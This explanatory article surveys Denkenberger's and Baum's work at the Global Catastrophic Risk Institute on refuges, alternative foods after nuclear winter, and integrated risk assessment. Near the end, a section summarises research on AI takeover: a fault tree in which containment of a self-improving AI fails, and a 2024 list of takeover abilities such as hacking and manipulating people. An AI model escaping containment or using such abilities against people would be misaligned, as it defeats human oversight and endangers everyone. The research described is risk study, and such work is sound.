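# David Denkenberger's work with Seth Baum and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

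## Who are Denkenberger, Baum and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and what did they write together?

David Denkenberger is an engineer who studies how to feed people after disasters that stop normal farming. Seth Baum is a geographer who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a nonprofit think tank that he and Tony Barrett founded in 2011. Denkenberger joined GCRI as a research associate in 2013. Over the next three years he and Baum published three works together, two about food and one about refuges.

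A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would do major harm to human civilization worldwide, though definitions differ on how severe the harm must be. In an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell, recorded in its notes *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), Baum said that some definitions include the Second World War, which did enormous damage but did little to change humanity's development over the very long term. Many people reserve the term for events that would greatly reduce what humanity and its descendants can ever achieve.

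Nuclear winter is the most common example in this literature. Smoke from cities burned in a nuclear war would cool and darken the planet, and harvests could fail even in countries that were not bombed. Prevention means making such a catastrophe less likely, for instance by settling disputes that could lead to war. Resilience is the ability to prepare for a harmful event, absorb it, recover from it and adapt to it. In *Introduction*, their editorial for a special issue of the journal *Futures*, Baum and Tonn (2015) count refuges and new ways of producing food as resilience. They put disarmament in a separate group because a war fought with fewer weapons would cause a milder nuclear winter. Everything Denkenberger and Baum wrote together is chiefly about resilience.

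### The two men

Denkenberger earned a bachelor's degree in engineering science at Pennsylvania State University in 2002, a master's in mechanical and aerospace engineering at Princeton, and a doctorate at the University of Colorado at Boulder in 2010, with a dissertation on a heat exchanger that he patented. His best-known work is *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), a book with Joshua Pearce on foods people could produce if conventional agriculture collapsed. He is now an associate professor of mechanical engineering at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, New Zealand, according to *David Denkenberger*, a page of the University of Alaska Fairbanks, where he previously taught. In a recent author biography, he describes himself as co-founder and a director of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), to which he gives half his income.

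Baum studied optics, applied mathematics and electrical engineering before completing a doctorate in geography at Pennsylvania State in 2012, with a dissertation on discounting in climate change assessment (Baum 2025, *Curriculum Vitae*). He has been GCRI's executive director since 2011 and has published on nuclear war, asteroids, artificial intelligence and contact with extraterrestrials, among many other subjects. In *Bio*, he describes his research in 2026 as drawing on political science, with attention to global catastrophic risk and the condition of democracy in the United States.

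### From a lecture to an affiliation

The food research began before Denkenberger had a post at GCRI. ALLFED's *Our History* traces it to 2011, when he read a paper called *Fungi and Sustainability*. Its author took comfort in the thought that fungi would survive the worst disaster and might prepare the planet for some later intelligent species. Denkenberger wondered whether people could survive by eating the mushrooms.

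Two years later, Denkenberger had a worked-out argument, which he presented in GCRI's series of online lectures over Skype. His talk on 22 August 2013, whose title began "Feeding Everyone", was about how to avert famine after a disaster that blocks sunlight or destroys crops. *August 2013 Newsletter* (Baum, 2013) lists it one week after a talk on the ethics of the far future by Nick Beckstead of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who soon became a critic of refuges.

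The talk was private and GCRI published no summary, but the abstract appeared in Baum's notice *Dave Denkenberger To Deliver Online Lecture On Post-Catastrophe Food Crisis 22 August*. It covers supervolcanoes, asteroid impacts, nuclear winter, crop diseases and the loss of all bees, among other causes. Denkenberger argued that after any of these, people could meet the calorie needs of everyone alive for about five years by making much of the world's vegetation edible, and could scale up production before existing food stocks ran out. He presented this as an order-of-magnitude argument, a rough calculation of whether the quantities are in the right range. More work was needed on whether the diet would be adequate. He proposed demonstration projects and emergency plans, and he thought the moral hazard was small, meaning that knowing about a backup food supply would do little to make people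 careless about the disasters.

GCRI appointed Denkenberger a research associate within weeks, in late August or the first half of September 2013. The announcement comes after the notice of a 28 August lecture in the order of posts on GCRI's blog, and a newsletter sent before another lecture, on 18 September, already calls him GCRI's newest research associate. *GCRI Welcomes Research Associate Dave Denkenberger*, the announcement by Baum, gives his field as "integrated assessment and response options". Integrated assessment is GCRI's study of all global catastrophic risks together, along with the actions that could reduce them and what those actions cost. Denkenberger was also working at the time as an energy efficiency engineer at a company called Ecova.

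Denkenberger therefore cannot have got his subject from GCRI. He arrived with the question, a first answer and a title that he and Pearce reused almost unchanged for a journal article in 2015. If the institute did shape his thinking, it more likely influenced how he later weighed food against other ways of reducing risk.

Denkenberger listed GCRI as an affiliation on papers from 2015 and 2016. In 2017 he founded ALLFED with Ray Taylor, who had worked as a medic on disaster response in Madagascar and had approached him after the book came out. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, which Turchin and Denkenberger published in 2018, still lists GCRI first among Denkenberger's affiliations, ahead of Tennessee State University and ALLFED. HuffPost's undated author page, *Dr. David Denkenberger*, describes him as both a GCRI associate and ALLFED's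 co-founder. A later biography by Denkenberger, from his years at Canterbury, omits GCRI. It is unclear when the affiliation ended or whether it ended formally.

### The joint works

"Resilience to global food supply catastrophes" is the earliest of the three. It appeared in June 2015, with Pearce, Alan Robock and Richelle Winkler as further co-authors, and surveys ways to feed people during a worldwide collapse of agriculture. The refuge paper, with Jacob Haqq-Misra, followed in September.

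The last is *Alternative foods as a solution to global food supply catastrophes*, a short article for general readers in the magazine *Solutions*. In it, Baum, Denkenberger and Pearce (2016) explained how people could make food from energy sources other than current sunlight, for example by growing mushrooms on felled trees or feeding natural gas to edible bacteria. They thought large-scale use should be reserved for desperate circumstances, because it would deplete natural resources and require difficult social coordination, but that some methods, such as growing mushrooms on logging waste, were worth using in ordinary times.

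### The refuge paper

A refuge is a place built or kept so that a small group can survive a global catastrophe and later rebuild. In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) start from the ethical premise that a permanent collapse of civilization would be an immense loss, because countless future lives depend on civilization lasting. A refuge for very few people could therefore be worth a great deal if those people ensured humanity's survival.

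They give a long list of qualities a refuge should have, most of which guard against a particular way it could fail. Isolation keeps out the catastrophe and its aftermath. Secrecy protects the inhabitants from desperate outsiders, and self-sufficiency protects them from shortages. People should live in the refuge continuously, because nobody can count on a warning, and it should be accessible so that others can still reach it. It has to be desirable enough that people agree to move in and pleasant enough that they can bear to stay. The inhabitants need a way to monitor the outside world, if only to judge when to leave. There must be enough of them to found a new population, and seeds, tools and libraries would help them rebuild society as well. Some of these qualities conflict. A place that people can reach quickly in an emergency is hard to keep secret, and one that is sealed for years is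 hard to make attractive.

The authors propose surface independence, meaning complete isolation from the Earth's surface, as the gold standard for refuges. Cold, darkness, fallout and infection would do their harm on the surface, and any hostile survivors would be there too. A surface-independent refuge could be underground, underwater or in outer space. Later writers have judged other refuges by this standard. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, for instance, rates islands as only partly meeting it because people can still reach them by sea and air.

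Isolation on this scale makes basic needs hard to meet, beginning with food. A stockpile is simple, but it takes up much of the space and eventually runs out. Growing plants by photosynthesis also freshens the air, but it can compromise the refuge's independence from the surface, because sunlight requires contact with it. Artificial light wastes energy when a generator turns fuel into electricity, when lamps turn electricity into light, and when plants turn light into food. Chemical synthesis makes food without plants and uses less energy for the same number of meals. Baum and colleagues think it could greatly improve a refuge's self-sufficiency, though it would be somewhat less pleasant.

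Saving energy underground also matters because nearly all the energy that people use in a closed space ends up as heat. Bodies, lamps and machines would slowly warm the refuge until nobody could live there. The inhabitants could send the heat to the surface, but that would require a connection they want to avoid. They could instead run pipes through the surrounding rock to spread the heat over a larger volume. Alternatively, the builders could choose a site beside running groundwater, which carries heat away, or inside a glacier, which absorbs it. This part of the paper is closest to Denkenberger's training in heat exchangers, though that does not prove that he wrote it.

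Baum and colleagues noted that aquatic refuges had received virtually no attention, and two years later Turchin and Green took up the idea in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*. They point out that rock grows hotter by about 25°C with each kilometre of depth, which makes bunkers much below one kilometre extremely difficult. A submarine is always surrounded by cold water, which keeps it cool with almost no extra effort. They propose converting a retiring American Ohio-class submarine, which carries a crew of 155 and could hold about five years of food. They estimate that refitting an old submarine would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. They still call refuges "Plan B", because they would prefer to eliminate the risks.

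A refuge in space would be the most isolated kind and the most expensive. Baum had told GiveWell in 2013 that, by general consensus, grain stores or bunkers on Earth were likely to be more cost-effective than putting more people in space, at least for the coming decades. The refuge paper proposes lowering the cost by "piggybacking" on missions that governments and companies send into space for science, politics or profit. If one of those missions could double as a refuge, only the cost of adapting it would have to be justified by its value as a refuge. This saves money only if someone wants a mission that could support a lasting population.

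### Beckstead's objection

The same issue of *Futures*, which Baum edited with Bruce Tonn, carried a sceptical paper on refuges, *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015). The paper, which went online in November 2014, responds to earlier proposals by Robin Hanson, Jason Matheny and Karim Jebari rather than to Baum and Denkenberger, but its argument applies to refuges in general. Beckstead writes that building a refuge is a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they will then be able to help civilization recover when nobody outside could do so alone. He thinks these conditions would seldom all hold.

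Hostile AI or an alien invasion would probably find the refuge and destroy it. Earthquakes and hurricanes leave so many survivors that a refuge adds nothing. Climate change and nearby supernovae do harm that lasts longer than anyone could stay in a refuge. Beckstead could find only two candidates for a period of intense destruction that only people in a refuge would survive, a pandemic engineered to kill everyone and a cobalt bomb (a nuclear weapon built to spread long-lived radioactive cobalt), and he doubts both. He also lists refuges that already exist by accident or for other purposes. Switzerland has bunker space for its entire population, nuclear submarines can stay under water for more than 90 days, and over 100 largely uncontacted peoples live far from any route of infection.

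Food crises are a more promising case for refuges, and the one closest to Denkenberger's work, but Beckstead observes that grain stocks, livestock and fisheries would dwarf a refuge's stores. The refuge's advantage would be that it is hidden, so a few people could keep enough to eat while everyone else fought over too little. An armed group that seized some grain elevators might do the same. After a social collapse, a refuge might also help by keeping skilled people, food and tools together in one well-coordinated group. Beckstead considers both possibilities worth further study.

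Baum and colleagues can answer some of Beckstead's objections. He notes that Swiss bunkers hold four and a half months of food, and that government and private shelters generally hold no more than about a year's supply. A refuge that makes its own food could last much longer. He also worries that officials would not reach their bunkers in time after a missile warning, and that submarine crews have too few women to found a population. The 2015 list of refuge qualities includes continuous habitation and a sufficient founder population for such reasons. A refuge that doesn't depend on the surface can also survive more kinds of disaster.

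It does nothing, however, about disasters that leave plenty of other people alive, which make up much of Beckstead's case. The disagreement depends mainly on the probability of a catastrophe that no bunker, submarine crew or remote tribe would survive but a better-built refuge would. Neither paper gives a figure for that probability. Baum and colleagues also don't say whether the money would do more good elsewhere, as Baum and Tonn acknowledge in their editorial. Beckstead has the stronger position on that question, but he only conjectures, without a detailed case, that other measures would do more to prevent an unrecoverable collapse. One measure he names is testing proposals for rapidly scaling up food production in a global food crisis. This was Denkenberger's other line of research, and he and Pearce had an article on it in the same issue.

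Baum returned to the subject of refuges with the geographer Vanessa Adams. In *Pandemic Refuges*, Baum and Adams (2023) studied China and Western Australia during the first two years of COVID-19. Estimates quoted in the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* put China's cases in that period at 1,358 per 100,000 people, compared with 98,556 in the United States. Baum and Adams concluded that a place with land borders and busy foreign trade can still serve as a refuge from a pandemic.

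## What is GCRI's integrated assessment, and where does resilience fit in it?

GCRI designed integrated assessment to compare the ways of reducing the risk of a global catastrophe, including refuges, disarmament, vaccines and grain stores. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the money for a refuge would do more good elsewhere. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2017) offers only the concept and "some initial work" towards it. GCRI was already using the phrase "integrated assessment" for Denkenberger's field in 2013, and in February 2015 Baum announced in *Updates* a book chapter that proposed a research agenda for it.

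The method starts from four questions: what the risks are, how big they are, what actions can reduce them, and by how much. The last two keep analysts from ranking the risks by size alone. A big risk may be a poor choice to work on if the available actions hardly affect it or cost too much.

### The ethical premise

Baum and Barrett begin with the ethical view that people should choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They count value equally wherever and whenever it occurs, so a person's welfare a million years from now matters as much as a person's welfare today.

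On this premise, a global catastrophe could destroy an enormous amount of value, because the Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years and humanity might settle other worlds. The size of the loss depends on whether the survivors die out, remain in a permanently collapsed state, or recover. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone is much larger than the difference between killing 99% and killing nobody. Baum and Barrett object that this assumes the remaining 1% would soon rebuild. If they never did, the loss could be comparable to extinction, and helping survivors recover could be nearly as valuable as preventing extinction.

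### The cost-effectiveness formula

Stakes this large make the arithmetic awkward. If humanity has any chance at all of lasting for ever, the expected value of protecting it is infinite, and so is the expected value of almost any action that helps. Baum and Barrett therefore rank actions by cost-effectiveness, using a formula they adapted from Barrett's own work:

ECE(a) = [(P(\*) − P(a)) / C(a)] × X

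Here ECE(a) is the expected cost-effectiveness of action a. P(\*) is the probability of a global catastrophe if nobody takes the action, P(a) is the probability if somebody does, C(a) is the cost of the action, and X is the severity of a global catastrophe. Since X is the same for every action, two actions can be compared by how much each reduces the probability of catastrophe per dollar.

Baum and Barrett note two problems with the formula, which they leave to a fuller analysis. It gives every global catastrophe the same severity, although they explain that extinction and a temporary collapse are very different losses. Also, X may not cancel if it is infinite, because infinity divided by infinity does not simply equal one.

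Resilience limits the harm a disaster does, and Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, shows how a formula about probabilities can include it. He sets a threshold of harm above which an event counts as a global catastrophe. A food reserve that keeps a nuclear winter below the threshold lowers the probability of global catastrophe, even though war is as likely as before. But a reserve that saved a billion lives would not lower that probability if the harm still exceeded the threshold. Barrett accepts that the choice of threshold can affect decisions, and he recommends checking whether a conclusion still holds when the threshold changes.

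### Packing the knapsack

A funder with a fixed budget cannot always just fund the best action, even knowing how cost-effective each one is. Baum and Barrett compare the choice to the knapsack problem in mathematics, where one large, valuable item may take up the room of several smaller ones that are worth more together.

Suppose a funder has $100 million. Action A would cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points for $60 million. Actions B and C would each cut it by 0.45 points for $50 million. A cuts the risk most per dollar, but it leaves $40 million, which is not enough for B or C. B and C together use the whole budget and cut the risk by 0.9 points, so the funder should choose them over A.

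That total assumes that B and C do not overlap. If both protect people from the same famine, the second may add little to the first. If together they cut the risk by only 0.55 points, A becomes the better choice. A funder cannot find this out by assessing B and C separately, so Baum and Barrett reword their questions to ask about systems of risk and "suites of actions".

For real decisions, Barrett suggests funding the most cost-effective measure first, then the next, until the money runs out. In the example, this shortcut picks A and misses the better pair. The loss is smaller when each measure costs little compared with the budget.

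One action can also change the value of another even when the two don't overlap. The American Economic Association, summarising a 2015 paper by the economists Martin and Pindyck, gives the example of a society that removes the threat of catastrophic climate change while deciding whether to deflect asteroids. Because it then faces less background risk, it should be somewhat less willing to pay to remove more. GCRI's formula doesn't account for this effect, because it values every percentage point of risk equally.

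### Four categories of risk

Baum and Barrett sort the risks by cause, because risks with similar causes often have a remedy in common.

| Category | Examples | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental change | Climate change, biodiversity loss | Clean energy, clean agriculture |
| Technology disasters | Artificial intelligence, biotechnology, geoengineering | Safe designs, governance of technology |
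| Large-scale violence | Nuclear war, biological war, bioterrorism | Arms control, better international relations |
| Natural disasters | Pandemics, asteroid collisions, solar storms | Disaster prevention, societal resilience |

Sharing solutions works best in the first and third rows. Cleaner energy and less meat would ease climate change, biodiversity loss and freshwater depletion at once, though they would do little about toxic industrial chemicals. Better relations between rival states make every kind of war less likely. Safe design is specific to each technology, and most ways of preventing natural disasters are specific to one hazard, since deflecting an asteroid does nothing about a solar storm.

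### Why resilience cuts across them

Resilience appears in the table as a remedy for natural disasters, but Baum and Barrett argue that it helps with nearly every risk on the list, failing only where the initial disaster kills everyone. The same food reserve would be useful after a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a large volcanic eruption, so a funder has less need to work out which is most likely. That estimate could decide whether a measure aimed at only one of them was worth buying.

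They describe two forms of resilience. The first keeps civilization running through a disaster. Factories can hold spare capacity instead of relying on "just-in-time" supply chains, and engineers can strengthen the parts that large networks depend on, such as ports and electrical transformers. Some of these measures help against only a few threats. Protecting the grid from solar storms, for example, also protects it from the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear weapon, but from little else.

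The second form helps survivors support themselves locally if civilization fails. Baum and Barrett put food stockpiles and alternative ways of growing food here, and cite Denkenberger's book with Pearce and the 2015 food paper. This placement is slightly odd, because Denkenberger's 2013 lecture was about feeding everyone alive, which would do at least as much to keep civilization from failing as to help survivors afterward.

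### Barrett's worked example

Barrett's paper comes closest to a trial run of the method. He compares a programme to track and redirect asteroids with a year's food for all seven billion people then alive. The asteroid programme would cost $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion. The food would cost $1.8 trillion, at 70 cents per person per day, which is roughly what the world's poorest people spend on food. He assumes that the food would remove between 10% and 90% of the risk of global catastrophe from asteroids, comets and nuclear war alike, and that the asteroid programme would remove the same share of the risk from visible asteroids only.

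If an analyst considers only asteroids and comets, the tracking programme is about 20 times as cost-effective as the food stockpile. The analyst would reject the stockpile, with a 0.999 probability of being right about those risks. When Barrett adds nuclear war, which he gives a most likely annual probability of 1 in 10,000 and a maximum of 1 in 1,000, the stockpile becomes about two and a half times as cost-effective as the tracking, though neither measure has changed.

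This is a good argument for studying the risks together, but it also limits what GCRI can claim for resilience. Justifying a stockpile that works against several disasters doesn't require knowing how the total risk divides between them, but the total must be large, because the stockpile costs 240 times as much as the asteroid programme. Nearly all of the total here comes from the estimate for nuclear war, which Barrett calls extremely simple. Baum and Barrett concede that the size of the risks still matters for comparing different actions.

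Barrett mainly wanted to know what better estimates would be worth. Suppose the best known measure cuts the risk by one point for $100 million, and research would reveal another that cuts it by two points for the same price. A funder could pay up to $100 million for the research and still pay no more per point than before. In Barrett's model, perfect information about the risks and the model's two measures would be worth $2 billion with nuclear war included and $400 million without it. Real research never removes all uncertainty, so these figures are upper limits, and he presents the whole model as an illustration.

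Barrett adds in a note that alternative foods might be more cost-effective than stockpiles, but he considers their effectiveness more uncertain because they are more complex. He cites Denkenberger and Pearce for the idea and thanks Denkenberger for comments. By 2017, then, GCRI's work on method included alternative foods as an option to weigh, and Denkenberger and the institute were drawing on each other's ideas.

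### Superintelligence as a limit

Artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than humans, is the main case in which Baum and Barrett think resilience might be useless. Such a system might kill everyone in pursuit of its goals, however people resisted, leaving no survivors to use stored food. They put disasters caused by physics experiments in the same class. They consider these a small portion of global catastrophic risks, but they are counting kinds of disaster, not adding up probabilities. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is by far the most likely catastrophe will therefore see much less value in resilience than their wording suggests.

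A superintelligence with safe goals might prevent other catastrophes, so Baum and Barrett argue that the decision to launch one should depend partly on how dangerous the world would be without it. By that reasoning, a society that could already survive a nuclear winter would have less to gain from risking a launch.

### Two weak points

Baum and Barrett consider the aftermath of a catastrophe the largest uncertainty in the subject, both in how little anyone knows about it and in how much depends on it. Asteroids are perhaps the best understood of the risks. Baum and Barrett cite a detailed study which found that an asteroid only 300 metres across could strike with 200 megatons of energy, the study's definition of a cataclysm, but nobody knows what such an impact would do to civilization. This gap is especially serious for resilience, because all of its benefit comes after the disaster has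 begun. An analyst can estimate how many asteroids a telescope will find far more easily than whether a population with enough food would keep its institutions. In its plans for 2019, GCRI called the aftermath of catastrophes a heavily neglected question and admitted that it was not a major focus of its own work either.

The other weak point is the ethics. Many people care less about the distant future than Baum and Barrett do, and many think morality is about following rules or having a good character rather than maximising a quantity. Their reply is mostly practical. When decision makers do not share their ethical premise, they suggest linking the risk to something those people already care about, such as by bringing up AI catastrophe in a discussion of AI and unemployment. They would also consult the people who have to act. The analyst can then drop actions that nobody can take, and raise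 the estimated cost of those that someone would first have to be persuaded to take.

*How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* offers a stronger reply. It argues that the danger to the billions of people now alive is reason enough for governments to do far more about catastrophes, whether or not future generations count. GCRI's formula can work either way because severity drops out of the comparison. The threshold is harder to agree on, since someone who counts only present people would set it by the number of deaths, while someone who counts future people would set it by whether civilization recovers. They could then rank the same food programme quite differently.

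### What GCRI has done with the method

Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) called integrated assessment GCRI's "flagship" project in *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*, its announcement of a talk Baum gave there in June 2017. GCRI's plans for 2019 call comparing risks the institute's "conceptual heart" but report that this work had never received significant funding. Donors almost always paid for work on a particular risk, and many asked for work on AI. Barrett had identified a related obstacle in 2017. The knapsack problem assumes that one person allocates one budget, but NASA, charities, companies and individual researchers each control a small part of the money and have other aims as well.

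In GCRI's *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction*, Baum himself called the analysis "somewhat controversial in our own minds", because good analysis takes a lot of time and decision makers often ignore it. He advised doing it in stages and skipping it where the choice is already clear. Energy conservation, for instance, reduces climate risk without spreading nuclear technology, so it can be recommended without quantifying both risks, and resilience has some of the same appeal.

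The institute has therefore built parts of the assessment but not the whole. The works in GCRI's *Publications*, a list that runs to 2024, include models of the probability and effects of nuclear war, and a study of whether nuclear explosives for deflecting asteroids would raise the risk from conflict more than they lowered the risk from asteroids. None of the titles indicates a numerical ranking of all the main risks and the measures against them. Others have not filled the gap either. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), by economists in Taiwan, estimates the benefit of halving all the non-natural risks together. Most cost-benefit studies, according to the paper, still consider one risk at a time. But the paper assumes the halving, so it does not show which measures a funder should pay for.

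AI has had the most attention. Barrett and Baum built a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that must all hold for a disaster to occur. A superintelligence would cause a catastrophe only if somebody creates an AI that can improve itself, attempts to contain it fail, its goals are dangerous, and nothing deters it from pursuing them. The model shows where people could intervene, but Baum and Barrett warn that the numbers put into it will often be uncertain.

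In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) turned from hypothetical AI systems to real ones and listed seven characteristics that an AI might need to cause a takeover catastrophe. Six are abilities, including hacking, long-range planning and manipulating people, and the seventh is having dangerous goals. The risk is the probability that the abilities suffice for a takeover multiplied by the probability that the goals would make it a catastrophe. Baum did not estimate either probability. He judged that the language models of mid-2024 fell well short, and recommended watching for warning signs.

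That judgement was about systems now more than two years old. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Axios that models "are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" (*Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). According to the same article, there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. On his website, Baum (2026) still considers an imminent takeover unlikely, with "some worrying uncertainty". An assessment of all the risks needs a figure for this risk, because the value of resilience relative to AI safety depends on it.

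Baum's interests have meanwhile moved towards politics. He now thinks experts like himself have cut ordinary citizens out of policy and contributed to the decline of American democracy by taking technical advice straight to officials. He would rather experts helped citizens organise.

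## What does the 2015 paper on food supply catastrophes argue?

In *Resilience to global food supply catastrophes* (2015), Baum, Denkenberger and colleagues argue that each region might have to feed itself if harvests failed everywhere. When harvests fail in one country, people elsewhere can send food, but in a global failure there may be no region with a surplus to send and no working transport to carry it. They compare three ways a region could feed itself: food stockpiles, whatever farming is still possible, and alternative foods, which do not depend on current sunlight.

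They define a global food supply catastrophe as one that exceeds humanity's resilience to disruptions to its food supply. The cause could be a single event, such as a nuclear war, or many simultaneous local failures. By this definition, a nuclear winter in which everyone still had enough to eat would not count. The threshold of harm that Barrett later used in GCRI's formula works the same way.

Baum and colleagues would prefer to prevent food supply catastrophes, but nobody can stop a volcano from erupting, and diplomacy may fail to prevent nuclear war. They think a reasonable estimate of the annual probability of nuclear war is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Eruptions as large as Toba's, in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, happen about once every 100,000 years. Most people now depend on food that others grow and transport, since only about 500 million of the world's 1.4 billion households are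 family farms.

### Three sources of food

| | Stockpiles | Farming | Alternative foods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost before a catastrophe | Very high | Little beyond ordinary farming | Mainly research and trials |
| Speed | Immediate | Depends on light and temperature | Months or years to scale up |
| Main limit | They run out | Cold and darkness | They use up trees and gas, and people may refuse them |

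In 2015 the world's stored food would have lasted about four to seven months. People can keep stockpiles close to home and need little training to use them. But a volcanic or nuclear winter can last for years, and building up a reserve to last that long would take food off the market when some 805 million people already had too little. Eating old stock before it spoils and replacing it would reduce this harm but not eliminate it.

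How much farming survives depends on the disaster. Baum and colleagues cite crop models of a war between India and Pakistan with 100 nuclear weapons of 15 kilotons each, in which maize production falls by 20% in the United States and winter wheat by 40% in China over the first five years. A large nuclear war between the United States and Russia could keep farmland below freezing for a year or two and stop nearly all agriculture for a year. After the smaller war, people could replace much of the lost food by eating crops that now go to livestock and biofuel. In normal times, that change alone would make 70% more crop calories available, enough for another four billion people.

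Alternative foods are meant for catastrophes that block more of the sunlight. Beetles, like mushrooms, can grow on chipped wood, and companies already make animal feed from bacteria that live on natural gas. Waste from one food can help produce another. Speed matters as much as efficiency, so rabbits are a better choice than cows, which eat the same plants but breed more slowly. The authors also suggest shipworms, saltwater clams that digest wood and can lay millions of eggs in a life of several months. The authors expect some people to resist such "weird" foods, though less so when desperate.

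Baum and colleagues conclude that society should prefer farming, then alternative foods, then stockpiles. They rank farming first because using sunlight does little harm, whereas alternative foods consume forests and gas reserves. They rank stockpiles last because of their high cost, although people would live on them immediately after a catastrophe, until factories and farms had scaled up the alternatives.

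### When food cannot travel

The best mix varies from place to place. Northern Maine could make much of its food from wood because it has many trees and few people. If transport still worked, the forests of northern Michigan could help feed Chicago, Detroit, or even Dallas, which has many people and few trees. Without transport, a city like Dallas would need a much larger stockpile.

Access to food depends on people's ability to pay as well as on working roads. Poverty already causes or worsens much of the world's hunger, and a catastrophe that wrecked the economy would leave more people unable to buy or barter for food. The authors therefore warn against judging resilience by the quantity of food alone, but they use quantity as a first approximation because distribution after a catastrophe is much harder to analyse.

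### The formula and the lifeboat

They measure resilience, R, as the food available divided by the food needed:

R = (St + Ag + AF) / (ρ × e)

St, Ag and AF are the calories from stockpiles, agriculture and alternative foods. ρ is the population, and e is the food energy each person needs. If R is at least 1, there is enough for everyone. Both supply and need change with time and place. A region needs an R of at least 1 throughout the catastrophe, because a surplus in the fifth year cannot help people who starved in the first.

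Suppose a town of 1,000 people has enough food for 600, so R is 0.6. If they share it equally, each person gets 60% of what they need every month, and all 1,000 may die. If 600 people get full rations instead, they can live. Baum and colleagues therefore think "some sort of lifeboat ethics", a phrase they take from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, is warranted when there is too little food to keep everyone alive. To save the most people, R should be exactly 1 for those who will survive and 0 for those who will not.

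The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that anyone who gets less than the full food requirement dies. At an R of 0.95, equal shares would probably leave everyone in the town thinner but alive. The authors acknowledge that their allocation assumes food can move freely from person to person, and that it leaves survivors no margin for mistakes. They do not discuss who would choose the survivors or how anyone could enforce the choice.

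If Denkenberger is right that alternative foods could feed everyone for up to five years without conventional farming, nobody would have to choose. He and Pearce argued this again in their 2014 book and 2015 article. The 2015 paper on food supply catastrophes reports the claim without testing it and describes several goals society could pursue if R can exceed 1. Society could maximise total food, but that ignores who gets it. It could maximise the lowest R that anyone experiences, which gives everyone the same margin of safety, or secure a fixed margin for as many people as possible. It could also protect a group just large enough for civilization to continue, which is close to the reasoning behind refuges.

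### A catastrophe year by year

The authors use a hypothetical catastrophe to show how an analyst might work out the size of a stockpile. Farm output immediately falls to 25% of the food needed, then rises by five percentage points a year until it returns to its normal level of 125% after 20 years. Alternative foods supply nothing in the first year, 35% of the need in the second, and the whole shortfall after that. Stockpiles cover the rest. The figures below are percentages of one year's need.

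| Year | Farming | Shortfall | Alternative foods | Stockpiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| 2 | 30 | 70 | 35 | 35 |
| 3 | 35 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 5 | 45 | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| 6 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 7 | 55 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 8 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 9 | 65 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| 10 | 70 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 11 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 12 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 13 | 85 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
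| 14 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 95 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | 600 | 490 | 110 |

With alternative foods, the stockpile has to hold 110% of a year's food, or about 13 months' worth. Without them, it would have to hold six years' worth, roughly 12 times what the world had. Even with alternative foods, existing stocks would need to double, or triple if they were at the low end of the range. The extra six to nine months' worth would cost about $0.9 trillion to $1.4 trillion at Barrett's price of $1.8 trillion for a year's food.

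The size of the stockpile needed depends heavily on how fast alternative foods arrive. If they came one year later, stockpiles would have to cover 75%, 70% and 30% in the first three years, and the total would rise from 110% to 175%. The authors invented everything in the example, including the scale-up rate, and say the results "have no policy significance". They offer the calculation to illustrate what a research programme could do with real data for each region.

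### Why not maximise resilience?

More stored food always means more resilience, so a society that tried to maximise resilience would never stop buying it. Baum and colleagues consider it "utterly implausible" that endless stockpiling could be best for society, and they apply the same reasoning to farming and alternative foods. Money spent on food resilience cannot go to preventing wars, or to aims unrelated to catastrophes. They want a portfolio that includes some resilience and some prevention.

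They direct this argument at risk analysts, including Linkov, Park and their colleagues, who had recommended prioritizing resilience when threats are uncertain. Baum and colleagues agree that food resilience is attractive because it helps against many threats, including unknown ones.

But someone could accept the argument and still want far more spent on resilience than governments spend now, because giving resilience priority doesn't require maximising it. The argument is more useful as a reason to ask how much resilience to buy. The paper's research agenda lists that question last because the answer depends on the probability of each catastrophe, the effectiveness and cost of each food, and how well societies withstand hunger.

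### What later research has changed

Researchers now have estimates of crop losses for a wider range of wars. In their review *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025) cite models in which a severe nuclear winter destroys up to about 90% of staple crops in the worst year. The 2015 paper's hypothetical scenario is slightly milder, since a fall from 125% of need to 25% is a loss of 80%. It also puts the worst year first. According to Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, temperatures would be lowest two to three years after the war, so people would have some time to prepare and good reason to save part of their stocks.

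A small regional war may cause a smaller global loss than the 2015 figures for America and China suggest. PreventionWeb reports a study in which world maize production falls by 7% after a regional war and by 80% after a global one. Researchers have also recently modeled a larger regional war between India and Pakistan, with 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each. Together, these weapons have about 17 times the explosive power of the arsenal in the 2015 example.

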